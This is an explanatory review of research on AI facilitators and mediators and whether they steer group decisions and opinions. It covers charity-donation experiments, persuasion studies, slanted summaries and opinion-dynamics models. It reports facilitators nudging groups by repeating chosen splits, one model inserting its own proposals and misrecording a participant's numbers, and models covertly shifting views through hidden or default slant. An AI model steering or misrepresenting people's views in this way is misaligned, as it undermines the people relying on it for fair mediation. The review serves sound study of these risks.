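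The most direct evidence that a live facilitator can change a decision by restating proposals comes from a Google DeepMind study, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026). Its 879 participants, a few of whom took part twice, divided $7,200 of real money among nine charities.

### The charity experiments

Participants worked in groups of three for three rounds, each covering three of the charities. In each round, each member privately split a budget among the three charities, discussed the split with the group by text for five minutes, and then privately split the budget again. The group's decision was the average of the three final splits.

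Groups that agreed more had more influence over the real donations. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a standard statistic:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

On the rescaled agreement measure, full agreement scores 100 and chance-level agreement scores 25. Three members who all choose a 40/40/20 split score 100, and so do three who all choose 50/50/0, so a facilitator could move money between charities without changing the score.

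In the first study, 68 groups each worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini in turn. A short prompt told each model to help the group agree on an exact split. In the second study, 225 groups each had one round without a facilitator and two with Gemini. In one of the Gemini rounds, the model's strategy was to summarize. In the other, it used a strategy the researchers call principles-based, watching for six problems, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons, and stepping in when one appeared. Both prompts told the model not to introduce ideas of its own.

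The table shows the main results of the second study.

| Measure | No facilitator | Summarizing | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus score before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Consensus score after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Share for the Global Fund for Women | Baseline | 3.8 points lower | 5.5 points lower |
| Human messages per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Variance in messages within a group | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
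| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither strategy significantly improved consensus. Parisi and colleagues describe the effects as consistently positive, but the consensus score rose less with the principles-based facilitator than with no facilitator. There wasn't much room for improvement, since at least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended with a score of 100.

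Both strategies reduced the share of money that went to the Global Fund for Women, which supports women-led organizations. Each discussion controlled about $9 on average, so the larger drop, 5.5% of the money, was worth about 50 cents per discussion. That is a trivial sum, but the same percentage of a city's grant budget would be a substantial amount.

### How one member's split became the group's

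Parisi and colleagues propose that the facilitators shifted money by repeating splits that members had suggested, including unusual ones. Repetition can turn a passing suggestion into an anchor, a number that pulls people's later judgments toward it. The number may also gain some authority when a supposedly neutral facilitator repeats it.

A transcript from the first study shows how this might happen. Three participants, under the names Bear, Badger and Alligator, had to choose between two animal charities and a charity that houses orphans. Bear wanted to give the animal charities 40% each and the orphans 20%. Badger also favored animals but gave no numbers. Alligator had chosen 50/50/0 but added, "I can definitely change".

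Gemini restated both splits and asked whether there was any room for the orphans. Nine seconds later, Bear offered to go up to 50% for each animal charity. Gemini described 50/50/0 as Bear's suggestion and asked if everyone was comfortable with it, or if anyone wanted to argue for a "smaller symbolic percentage" for the orphans. It then asked the members who hadn't yet agreed, one by one, until all three had said yes.

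Gemini stated the 50/50/0 split in five consecutive messages in under 90 seconds. It mentioned 40/40/20 once and never took up Alligator's offer to change. The members were delighted with the result, and Bear wrote "proud of us".

Bear might have conceded without Gemini's message, since it came only seconds after Alligator's. But in another transcript, a group without a facilitator did not adopt a similar proposal. One member wanted to split everything between two charities and give the Global Fund for Women nothing. Another member restated this and said it was also an option. The group still settled on 20% for the women's charity, between the first member's zero and the 30% a third member wanted. The researchers chose these transcripts as illustrations, so they can't show how often either outcome occurs.

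In one group, GPT-5 mini introduced its own proposals and misrecorded a participant's. It opened by offering three splits, including one labeled "urgent need" that gave half of the money to humanitarian aid in Sudan, and one member picked that option. Later, a participant called Swan asked for "40-40-20" and explained that the 20 was for the rainforest charity. The model recorded 40% for the rainforest and 20% for Sudan. Its last proposal was 21% for the rainforest, 34% for a children's charity and 45% for Sudan. With Swan's numbers in the right order, it would have been 14%, 34% and 52%. The error involved no political lean, but it moved about seven points from Sudan to the rainforest. Time ran out before anyone responded to the proposal.

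### Anchoring is different from political lean

If a facilitator only amplifies what members propose, the direction of the shift depends on who happens to speak. The same model could push one group toward a charity and another away from it.

Suppose most people would give a charity 30%. One member proposes 10% in half of the groups and 50% in the other half. If hearing the facilitator repeat that number moves each group five points toward it, half of the groups end up five points lower and half five points higher. The facilitator has steered every group without changing the average across groups, so an unchanged average doesn't rule out substantial anchoring.

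Anchoring alone therefore can't explain why the average for the Global Fund for Women fell. Something must also have given low numbers more influence than high ones. If three-quarters of the unusual proposals were low, the average in the example would fall by 2.5 points, and the participants would have set the direction of the shift. The model might instead have set it, if the facilitator repeated low proposals more often than high ones.

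Researchers could tell these explanations apart by comparing all the splits that members proposed with the ones the facilitator repeated. Parisi and colleagues published a count of common words and phrases in the facilitators' messages, such as "split" and "proposed". This count suggests that the facilitators restated numbers, but it does not show whose numbers they were.

A left-leaning model would presumably favor a women's rights charity, so the fall doesn't look like the leftward lean that many audits have found in chatbots.

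Anchoring doesn't explain the results very well either. Parisi and colleagues say that the summarizing facilitator in particular restated proposals, yet the drop was larger with the principles-based one. In a published transcript of a discussion about the Global Fund for Women, a principles-based facilitator asked what had influenced people's choices and didn't repeat any of their percentages.

Asking repeatedly for reasons may hurt causes that are harder to explain, because doubts about them may then count for more. The participant who wanted to give the women's charity nothing, for example, called it "too vague" and asked what the money was used for. This explanation is speculative, but it would fit the larger drop better than restatement does.

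### How much weight the charity result can bear

The researchers planned the experiment to measure consensus. They call the steering analysis exploratory and did not calculate how many groups it would need. Comparing nine charities under two strategies also gives 18 chances to find a difference. Both drops would remain significant after a strict correction for 18 tests, which would require a p-value below about 0.003, because both had p-values below 0.001.

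A more serious concern is that members of the same group don't answer independently. After a discussion that ends in full agreement, three members' answers contain no more information than one. If the test counted each participant separately, it could have understated the standard errors by a factor of up to √3, or about 1.7. With the full √3 correction, a result at p = 0.001 would become about p = 0.06.

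The comparison also used only the final splits. Some groups will have liked the women's charity less from the start, and by chance, more of those groups could have discussed it with a facilitator. The researchers had everyone's initial splits, so comparing how much the splits changed would have been a better test.

They also found larger shifts for charities on which participants without a facilitator gave more varied answers, and suggest this is because facilitators had more unusual proposals to repeat. But chance differences between conditions are also larger where answers vary more, so the pattern is weak evidence for anchoring.

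The setting may have made anchors unusually strong. Members had five minutes, knew little about the charities and gained influence by agreeing, so they had good reason to settle on any split that everyone could see. People with strong views on abortion or immigration would probably be harder to move. The study also had no human facilitator for comparison. Parisi and colleagues reasonably reply that nobody hires one for a five-minute meeting, but a person who recaps proposals might shift decisions just as much.

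The 5.5-point figure is therefore provisional, but it is still a good reason to check where a group's decision moved as well as whether the members agreed.

### Facilitators that avoid anchors

Some of the same researchers have since worked on a facilitator that is less likely to anchor a group. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, had a language model write its own facilitation rules based on recorded discussions and participants' feedback. One of its 53 rules is to present the first concrete proposal as one of several options rather than endorse it right away. The rules also favor asking focused questions over offering ready-made numbers.

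The new facilitator sent about 25% fewer messages than facilitators with expert-written prompts, and participants reported less friction. But the experiment doesn't show whether the rules reduced anchoring, because Liu and colleagues didn't test groups without a facilitator, and their groups chose a single charity instead of splitting a budget.

Restating numbers may still be useful. In another task, people negotiated over how to share up to $10. Agreements that left some of the money unclaimed by mistake rose from 3 of 130 with the expert prompts to 12 of 138 with the new facilitator. The difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, but reading the numbers back would have caught such errors. A facilitator could do this after the members have agreed, when repeating a number can no longer favor it over the alternatives.

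### Feeling included and being included

In the second charity study, participants significantly preferred having a facilitator. When asked why, 90 people who preferred the summarizing facilitator and 106 who preferred the principles-based one mentioned inclusivity. Yet speaking turns did not become more equal, and people wrote slightly fewer messages. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

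Participants' ratings don't quite support the idea that they felt more included with a facilitator, since they felt about as heard without one. The number of turns a person takes is also a crude measure of inclusion, because someone who writes two messages and sees the group take up her point may well be more included than someone who writes six that everybody ignores.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, found the opposite mismatch. More groups heard new facts from every member when an AI facilitated, but members did not feel any more able to contribute or to influence the decision. The researchers gave each member of a five-person group different facts about three fictional cities and asked the group to choose one to host a sporting event. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of groups with GPT-4o as facilitator, compared with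 39% without a facilitator and 47% with another participant in that role. GPT-4o often called on people by name.

An AI moderator can make people feel less included. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) tested a bot that raised arguments missing from a discussion of AI in healthcare. Participants used a wider range of arguments, but the comments were not spread more evenly among them. In most versions of the second experiment, participants with the bot rated the discussion as less representative than those without it did. An organizer therefore needs to check both the transcript and the ratings to know whether a facilitator includes everyone.

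### When there is a correct answer

A facilitator's influence can also be clearly good. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. All members saw four ratings per candidate, and each also saw two that the others could not. Their private ratings pointed them toward different candidates, so they had to combine them to find the best one.

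The AI facilitator summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for another candidate when the group seemed to be settling on one. It was told what kind of information each member held but not the ratings, so it couldn't identify the right candidate. All three members chose the right candidate in 26 of 46 groups with a shared facilitator (56.5%), compared with 15 of 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6%). Groups whose facilitator messaged each member privately had the same result as those with a shared one.

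Some of this gain may have come from more agreement rather than better judgment. A group succeeded only if its vote was unanimous, and facilitation made unanimity much more likely. A lone dissenter who gave in to a majority that was already right would turn a failure into a success. In 11 facilitated groups, no member had enough information by the end to identify the right candidate, but six of these groups chose that candidate. Only one of eight such groups did so without a facilitator. Better sharing of information can't explain those six correct choices, though the numbers are tiny.

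An AI facilitator does not always improve a group's decision. In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, 23% of groups with the AI facilitator chose the best city, compared with 31% without a facilitator and 30% with a human one, and the differences were not significant. Their task was harder than the hiring task in one respect, because every member's own facts favored the same wrong city. Their facilitator also posted every 90 seconds, while the one in the hiring task posted only when it judged that a message would help.

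Still, influence is much easier to judge when the task has a correct answer. If a facilitator repeats one member's praise for a candidate and the group switches to that candidate, researchers can check whether the switch was an improvement without knowing exactly why it happened. They can't do this for donations to the Global Fund for Women, because there is no correct amount to give. The groups that gave it less may have followed a number the facilitator kept repeating, or they may have thought harder about where the money would do the most good.

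The same intervention can therefore be helpful in one setting and questionable in another. Arguing for a rival candidate is useful when a group's first favorite is often wrong. In a discussion about closing a street to cars, a facilitator that did this would always argue for the less popular option, and nobody could check afterwards whether the group was right to listen.

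## Whether participants take on a model's slant

Researchers have tested whether a slanted draft would change group members' own opinions mainly by studying people who wrote, chatted or read alone with a model. In most of these experiments, they told the model which side to favor, so the results show what a strong slant can do. A few experiments used models with only their default lean, which is closer to the case of a mediator that nobody meant to bias.

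### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's early model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to argue that social media is good or bad for society, depending on the group.

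People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its side in their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the positive assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The two assistants shifted survey answers by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. These effects are small, and less than half the size of the effect on the posts (0.5).

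Few participants noticed the slant. Of those whose views the assistant supported, 10% thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views it contradicted. Even in the second group, more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues later ran two experiments with over 2,500 people on more divisive questions, such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people with a slanted assistant moved almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people without one. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. A disclaimer like the usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes did not protect them, but such a notice warns about errors rather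 than slant. A warning that names the side a text favors might work better, though an organizer could give one only after measuring the slant.

Even people who used none of the suggested text showed the shift, as Scientific American also reports. These people weren't a random sample, but in the 2023 experiment, participants who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who rejected everything were probably not already inclined to agree with it. A group member who rejects a slanted draft might therefore still be influenced by reading it.

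### Models told to take a side in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of persuasive conversation. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues in experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. With a basic instruction to be persuasive, the models moved people by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with a control group. An instruction to use facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points.

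Some participants only read a 200-word persuasive message, which is closer to reading a mediator's draft than a conversation is. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points (41%) more persuasive than its message, so the message alone must have moved people by about 7 points (2.94 / 0.41). A one-sided text not much longer than a group statement can therefore change opinions on its own, though a draft that has to include both sides has less room to argue for one.

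Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a selection step similar to the Habermas Machine's. A model generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a reward model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive. The Habermas Machine's reward model predicts endorsement instead, so its selection step might not have the same effect. But a builder who trained a mediator to reduce disagreement as much as possible might unintentionally train it to persuade participants.

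*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a 2025 Nature study of the 2024 US presidential election, found smaller shifts than the UK study. More than 2,000 people talked to a model that advocated for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The journal's referees, commenting on a submitted version, describe shifts of two to three points on a 100-point scale. The shifts may have been smaller because most Americans already had firm opinions of Trump.

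Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, studied both opinions and decisions. They instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo to be liberal, conservative or neutral, without telling their 299 participants, who were all Democrats or Republicans. In one task, participants discussed little-known political topics, such as multifamily housing, with the model. In five of eight comparisons, participants who used a slanted model moved significantly further toward its slant than those who used the neutral one.

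In the other task, each participant played a mayor dividing leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They proposed a split, discussed it with the model and then chose a final one.

Democrats who worked with the conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who worked with the liberal model raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. These shifts are about as large as the fall in donations to the women's charity in the facilitation study, but the cause is clearer here because the researchers set the slant themselves.

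The slanted models differed from the neutral one in what they stressed, with the conservative model emphasizing security and the liberal one fairness, but their persuasive techniques weren't noticeably different. A mediator's draft could be slanted in the same way.

About 54% of the people who talked to a slanted model recognized that it was biased, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that this reduced its influence. Only about 100 people recognized the bias, and they may have differed from the others in many ways, so recognizing bias could still help somewhat. People who said they knew more than average about AI were less influenced in a few of the comparisons, but this evidence is also weak.

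### Models with only their default lean

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 695 US voters discuss the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 3 70B. They did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but all three consistently favored Biden. Before and after five exchanges with a model, participants divided 100 points between the candidates to show which way they leaned. Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4. The three models raised his share by 1.5 to 2.3 points relative to a control group of 240 people who wrote down their own thoughts instead.

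Potter and colleagues emphasize that Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. Small shifts in opinion can change this lead a lot, because they counted anyone above 50 as a Biden voter. A neutral person who moved from 50 to 51 added a whole vote.

The table shows Biden's average share before and after, with the models in order of how strongly they favored him.

| Model | Initial Trump supporters | Initially neutral |
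|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6.8 → 7.6 | 50 → 57.0 |
| Claude 3 | 9.1 → 12.6 | 50 → 52.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.2 → 11.5 | No significant change |

The most slanted model moved neutral people most and Trump supporters least. Some Trump supporters complained of the models' bias and moved further toward Trump. An obvious slant may therefore put off people who disagree with it, while a milder one may still persuade them, but three models are too few to establish this.

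The experiment also had no balanced model for comparison. Some people may have changed their views because they learned something accurate about a policy rather than because of how the model presented it.

Aldahoul and colleagues compared default lean with deliberate advocacy more directly. They asked 1,523 Americans to support or oppose proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Participants first had a three-minute chat with a model about some topics but not others. For each topic, the researchers picked the models that had given the most liberal and most conservative survey answers. They told some of these models to argue a side and others only to stay on topic.

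The instruction to argue a side increased the models' effect by 10.6 percentage points. Without it, the estimated effect was −0.2 points, and people ended up no closer to the position the model had taken in the survey. This is good evidence that a model doesn't pull people strongly toward its survey answers in a short chat, but it doesn't rule out a small pull. If opinion on a proposal is evenly split, the 95% interval includes a gap of up to about 4 points in the expected direction between people who talked to liberal models and people who talked to conservative ones. A shift like the one Potter and colleagues found could easily fall within that range.

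It's also unclear how much slant participants encountered. Conversations with uninstructed models ended on the expected side only 50% of the time, compared with 60% when the models were told to argue. The models' survey answers may not have carried over into what they wrote, just as those answers poorly predicted the tilt in edited posts. In the study by Potter and colleagues, by contrast, the lean was visible in the conversations.

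### Reading a slanted summary

Experiments with summaries come closest to mediation, but there are few. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two historical events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. The summaries, all factually accurate, came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote default, liberal and conservative versions. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

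On a five-point scale from extremely conservative to extremely liberal, readers of the default summaries averaged 3.57 and readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. The liberal version moved people about twice as far (0.28), and the conservative version moved them 0.13 in the other direction. Shu and colleagues describe the default result as a shift from a moderate stance toward a somewhat liberal one, which overstates a difference of a tenth of a point.

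Still, this is the best evidence that a summary can move opinions when nobody has told the model to take a side. The main weakness is that Wikipedia isn't a perfectly neutral baseline, and a slight lean in its articles would account for part of the difference. Both events also involved left-wing causes, and a model might summarize a tax revolt differently.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health issues, with or without an AI summary written to stress either benefits or harms. The summaries shifted attitudes toward their side by about 0.25 standard deviations. Summaries about harms also reduced support for related policies by 0.23 standard deviations, while those about benefits had no significant effect on it.

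A summary of harms changed attitudes more when it appeared at the top of the page than in the middle. Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew less about the issue. Both results matter for consultations, where an official may read the summary first and know little about the subject.

No published experiment seems to have given people a deliberately slanted statement of their own group's views and then measured what they thought, so the evidence on mediation is indirect. A group statement differs from the texts studied so far in ways that could make people either more or less likely to take on a slant.

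### What changes when the text speaks for a group

People can easily dismiss a chatbot's answer as a machine's opinion. In the election experiment by Potter and colleagues, people who were more excited than concerned about AI moved 2.6 points toward Biden, while those who distrusted it moved only 1.0. One participant wrote, "I don't trust a robot about politics". Distrust of AI may protect people less from a slanted group statement, because the statement presents its contents as the views of the other members. People also tend to conform to what they believe a majority thinks, so they should be more likely to adopt a slant when it is presented in the group's name.

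The Habermas Machine results are consistent with this idea but don't prove it. Groups converged when they had a shared statement, but not when they only read one another's opinions. A better test would show the same slanted text to two sets of people, telling one that it was their group's view and the other that it was a chatbot's answer.

A group statement, however, usually has to include more than one view, which should make participants less likely to take on a model's slant. Aldahoul and colleagues tested a model instructed to present both sides and found no detectable effect on opinions. A slightly slanted draft is probably closer to what that model wrote than to what a model told to argue one side would write.

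Letting members criticize a draft should also reduce uptake, because they can have a slant removed before they vote, but only if someone notices it. In the writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people whose views the slant opposed were three times as likely to notice it, so the most useful critiques will probably come from them. But most of them didn't notice it either, and a person can object to one sentence and still be influenced by the rest.

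Participants may also be less likely to take on a model's slant if they write down their opinions before seeing its text. Habermas Machine participants do this, whereas people with a writing assistant saw suggestions while they were still working out what to say. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. This precaution takes little effort, but no experiment described here tested whether it works.

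When several people read the same draft, each of them has a chance to spot the slant. Suppose a draft favors closing a street to cars, and the group contains three supporters of closure and two opponents. If each supporter has a 10% chance of noticing and each opponent a 30% chance, as in the writing experiment, the probability that at least one of them notices is

1 − 0.9³ × 0.7² = 0.64

In an open discussion, a participant who noticed the slant could alert the others. The Habermas Machine keeps critiques private, so the warning reaches other members only if the model includes it in the revised draft. A real mediator's slant would probably also be harder to spot than that of an assistant told to argue one side. If nobody notices it, the shared draft pushes everyone in the same direction, and members may take each other's agreement as confirmation.

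### How long the effect lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. The referees of the election study in Nature report that about a third of its effect lasted that long. Both figures come from conversations with models told to persuade. The studies of default lean and of summaries measured opinions only immediately afterward, so it isn't known whether those smaller shifts last.

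If the effect of a persuasive message faded as fast as that of a conversation, a 7-point shift would shrink to less than 3 points in a month. But this fading gives little protection to a group that votes minutes after reading a draft, as the Habermas Machine's participants do, because the decision stands even if members' opinions later drift back. Waiting a few weeks before the vote would let some of the slant's effect fade, but what members had learned from each other's good arguments might fade too.

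## How small tilts accumulate over rounds, layers and networks

Most experiments on uptake measure what one slanted text or conversation does to one person. But people may read an AI mediator's text several times and talk in between with others who have read it. A tilt that has little effect in a single draft could grow through this repetition and discussion. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* models mathematically how this could happen.

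### The invisible neighbor

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues extend a model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, and that other researchers have since tested on human groups. In each round, everyone averages their own starting opinion with the opinions they perceive around them, and the AI changes what they perceive:

x_i(t+1) = L_i · x_i(0) + (1 − L_i) · Σ_j W_ij · f(x_j(t))

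Here x_i(t) is person *i*'s opinion after *t* rounds, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), and x_i(0) is their starting opinion. L_i is their stubbornness, the weight they keep on that starting opinion. W_ij is the share of their attention that goes to person *j*. These shares add up to 1, and Σ_j adds up the contributions of everyone they listen to. The function *f* turns the opinion somebody holds into the opinion others perceive after the AI has handled the text. Its simplest form is a straight line:

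f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v

The AI treats the position *v* as neutral, so it leaves an opinion at *v* unchanged. It moves every other opinion toward *v*, and *m*, which lies between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the distance that remains. If *m* is 0.8 and *v* is 0.6, an opinion of 0.3 becomes 0.36 and an opinion of 0.8 becomes 0.76. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone in every round and whose own opinion never changes.

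If the AI handled everybody's starting opinion once, the average would move by (1 − m) times the distance from the starting average to *v*. This is the one-off bias. To find the final shift, suppose that everyone has the same stubbornness *L* and that the network is balanced, meaning that everyone has the same total influence on others. The average then ends up shifted by the one-off bias multiplied by

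(1 − L) / (L + (1 − L)(1 − m))

For example, suppose *L* is 0.3, *m* is 0.8, *v* is 0.6 and the starting average is 0.45. The one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. Multiplying it by the factor 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.59, gives a final shift of about 0.048. This raises the average to about 0.50, so a group that leaned slightly against a proposal ends up almost evenly split.

The shift builds up over several rounds. In this example the average rises by 0.021 in the first round, 0.012 in the second and 0.007 in the third. After two rounds the total rise is 0.033, barely more than the one-off bias. Amplification is therefore a smaller worry for a session with one draft and one revision than for an online forum where people exchange AI-edited text for months.

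The formula describes an AI that edits each person's messages, but it also applies to a mediator that gives everyone a single merged statement. Because *f* is a straight line, tilting each opinion and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then tilting.

Stubbornness limits the shift. The factor exceeds 1 only if m(1 − L) > L, which is impossible once people give their starting opinions at least half the weight. If L were 0.9 in the example, the final shift would be only 0.003.

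The factor is largest for an AI that hardly changes anything, so a large factor doesn't mean a large shift. If *m* were 0.5, the factor would fall to 1.08, but the one-off bias would be 0.075 and the final shift 0.081.

### The simulated maximum of 8.9

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower connections. They replaced the straight line with curves fitted to Gemma 3 12B's edits from their audit. Some users always posted the AI's version and the rest never did. They ran each simulation 20 times, with 100 rounds per run.

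The more biased the AI was on a topic, the further the average opinion moved in the direction of that bias. On abortion, with 60% of users posting the AI's version, the shift compared with no AI use was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, depending on assumptions about how stubborn people are and how many start out in favor. With the straight-line formula, a ratio of 8.9 would require people to give their own starting opinions a weight of about 0.1 or less. The ratio might therefore describe people who mostly repeat what they hear, although the fitted curves could produce large ratios in other ways.

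The simulation used a real network, but the researchers invented the users' opinions. They assigned each user at random to one of two camps and drew starting opinions from a bell curve centered on 0.25 for one camp and 0.75 for the other. People on real platforms tend to follow others who agree with them, so a simulated user probably heard from more opponents than a real one would. This could make the AI's influence look larger or smaller than it would be on a real platform. The results were similar on networks from Facebook and Google Plus, but those simulations used the same kind of invented opinions.

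### Summaries of summaries

A tilt can also accumulate without anyone changing their mind, if a model keeps summarizing its own summaries. Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose a layered process that would let an AI mediator serve 1,000 residents. The residents would first find common ground at 100 virtual tables of ten. The mediator would then merge the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and merge the ten resulting statements into one.

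To illustrate the risk with invented numbers, suppose that the residents' average opinion is 0.45, *v* is 0.6 and *m* is 0.9 at every layer. The table statements then average 0.465, the cluster statements 0.479 and the final statement 0.491. If the mediator merged all 1,000 opinions at once with the same pull, the result would be 0.465, so the two extra layers nearly triple the tilt. After *k* passes, an opinion that started at *x* is at

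v + m^k (x − v)

This formula has no term for stubbornness, so with enough layers the text would end up at *v* whatever the residents thought. In practice, though, a model might merge ten opinions more faithfully than 1,000, so three layers that each pull weakly toward *v* could do less harm than one that pulls strongly.

Criticism between layers could undo some of the tilt. If residents' critiques removed half of the tilt each layer added, the final statement would be at 0.471 instead of 0.491, which is a good reason to collect critiques at every layer and not just at the end. Tessler, Evans and colleagues expect the layers to help with oversight because residents could inspect the statements at each level, whereas a single statement that merges 1,000 opinions is hard to check.

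A resident at a table of ten knows her own opinion and may have a fair idea of the others', so she can compare the table's statement with those. At the top layer, she might compare the final text with her cluster's statement, but that statement has already picked up two layers of tilt, and she could spot only what the last merger added. To catch the earlier tilt, an organizer would have to compare the final text with a random sample of the original opinions.

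Tessler, Evans and colleagues also suggest training a model to write critiques, since earlier research found that such critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. This might work well for catching invented opinions or missing reasons, but it would work less well for a tilt that the critic shares with the mediator.

The best evidence on repeated summarizing comes from *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026), which passed texts through chains of 100 AI steps. At each step, Gemini 3.0 Flash received the previous text and an instruction to share the important parts. In one study, ten texts about artificial sweeteners started out ranging from very hesitant (2.4 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness) to absolutely certain (7.2), and all of them ended close to 4.4. The hesitant texts became more confident and the confident ones less so, as *f* would predict if *v* were 4.4.

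Another text set out three perspectives on how organizations should handle personal data. On average, 0.91 of them survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The measure counted keywords, so it may have missed perspectives that the model had reworded. Still, in a separate study, a news article lost most of its hedges, quotations and percentages within a few steps, so even three layers could remove a lot.

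Despite these losses, the text about personal data stayed low in advocacy. Its average score rose from 1.04 to 1.88 on a five-point scale, as scored by a language model. The chains are therefore better evidence that layers flatten opinions and drop perspectives than that they push a group left or right. A relay also differs from a merger, because a reason dropped from one table's statement may still appear in the nine others in its cluster.

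The instructions probably matter too. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps with older models and fitted a straight line between a property of the first text, such as its toxicity, and the same property of the last. They found a stronger pull when the task was open-ended, such as taking inspiration from a text, than when the models had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning. A mediator's task is more open than rephrasing because it has to invent a compromise.

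### When every mediator has the same tilt

Suppose the 100 tables use 100 different mediators, each with a random tilt that is typically 0.05 in either direction. If the tilts are independent, most of them cancel, and the average of the 100 statements is typically off by only 0.005. If every mediator has the same tilt of 0.05, the average is off by 0.05, and adding more tables doesn't help.

An organizer who uses one model at every table gets the second result. Buying models from several companies would help only if their tilts differed. In the audit of edited posts, models from different families had largely similar biases across topics. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest this may reflect overlapping training data. The same concern applies if hundreds of councils in a country each run a small consultation with one of a few popular chatbots. Each result might look normal on its own, but all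 of them could be off in the same direction.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), a study of repeated translation, adding more models or languages to a chain often increased the distortion. Errors carry over from one model to the next in a chain, whereas errors at separate tables can cancel out. Using different models at different tables would therefore probably make more sense than passing one text through several models.

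### Debates between models

Simulated debates offer some further evidence, although they involve no humans. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had groups of models choose between two options, look at each other's choices and choose again. In one task, the models assigned jobs to either a woman's or a man's name. There was no right answer, so any agreement on one option showed a bias.

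At a low sampling temperature, which makes the models' outputs less random, even a weak initial bias grew into near-complete agreement within a few rounds. Okawa's theory predicts this when the models' tendency to conform, multiplied by the number of others each can see, is large enough compared with the temperature.

Mixing models weakened the effect. Okawa varied the strength and direction of an added bias in groups of three and scored the final choices from −1 (all for one option) to 1 (all for the other). Scores ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in groups of identical models and from −0.5 to 0.2 in groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) similarly found that conversations between copies of one model cluster more tightly than conversations between different models.

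Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, tested political drift more directly. They had models play a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American in ten-round debates. The Republican usually moved toward the other two, who mostly stayed where they were. One of the exceptions was the basic debate on gun control, in which the Republican softened at first and then opposed it more strongly than before. The models were small, and another small model scored their positions, so its own lean may have affected the results.

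A newer experiment shows that these debates are a poor guide to human groups because their results depend on the model used. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) tested six language models in discussions of subsidies for electric cars, with ten copies of the same model in each group. After 20 rounds, the spread of opinions had fallen from 0.47 to 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only to 0.36 with Claude Sonnet 5. The Friedkin–Johnsen model of opinion change was the best fit for three of the six language models.

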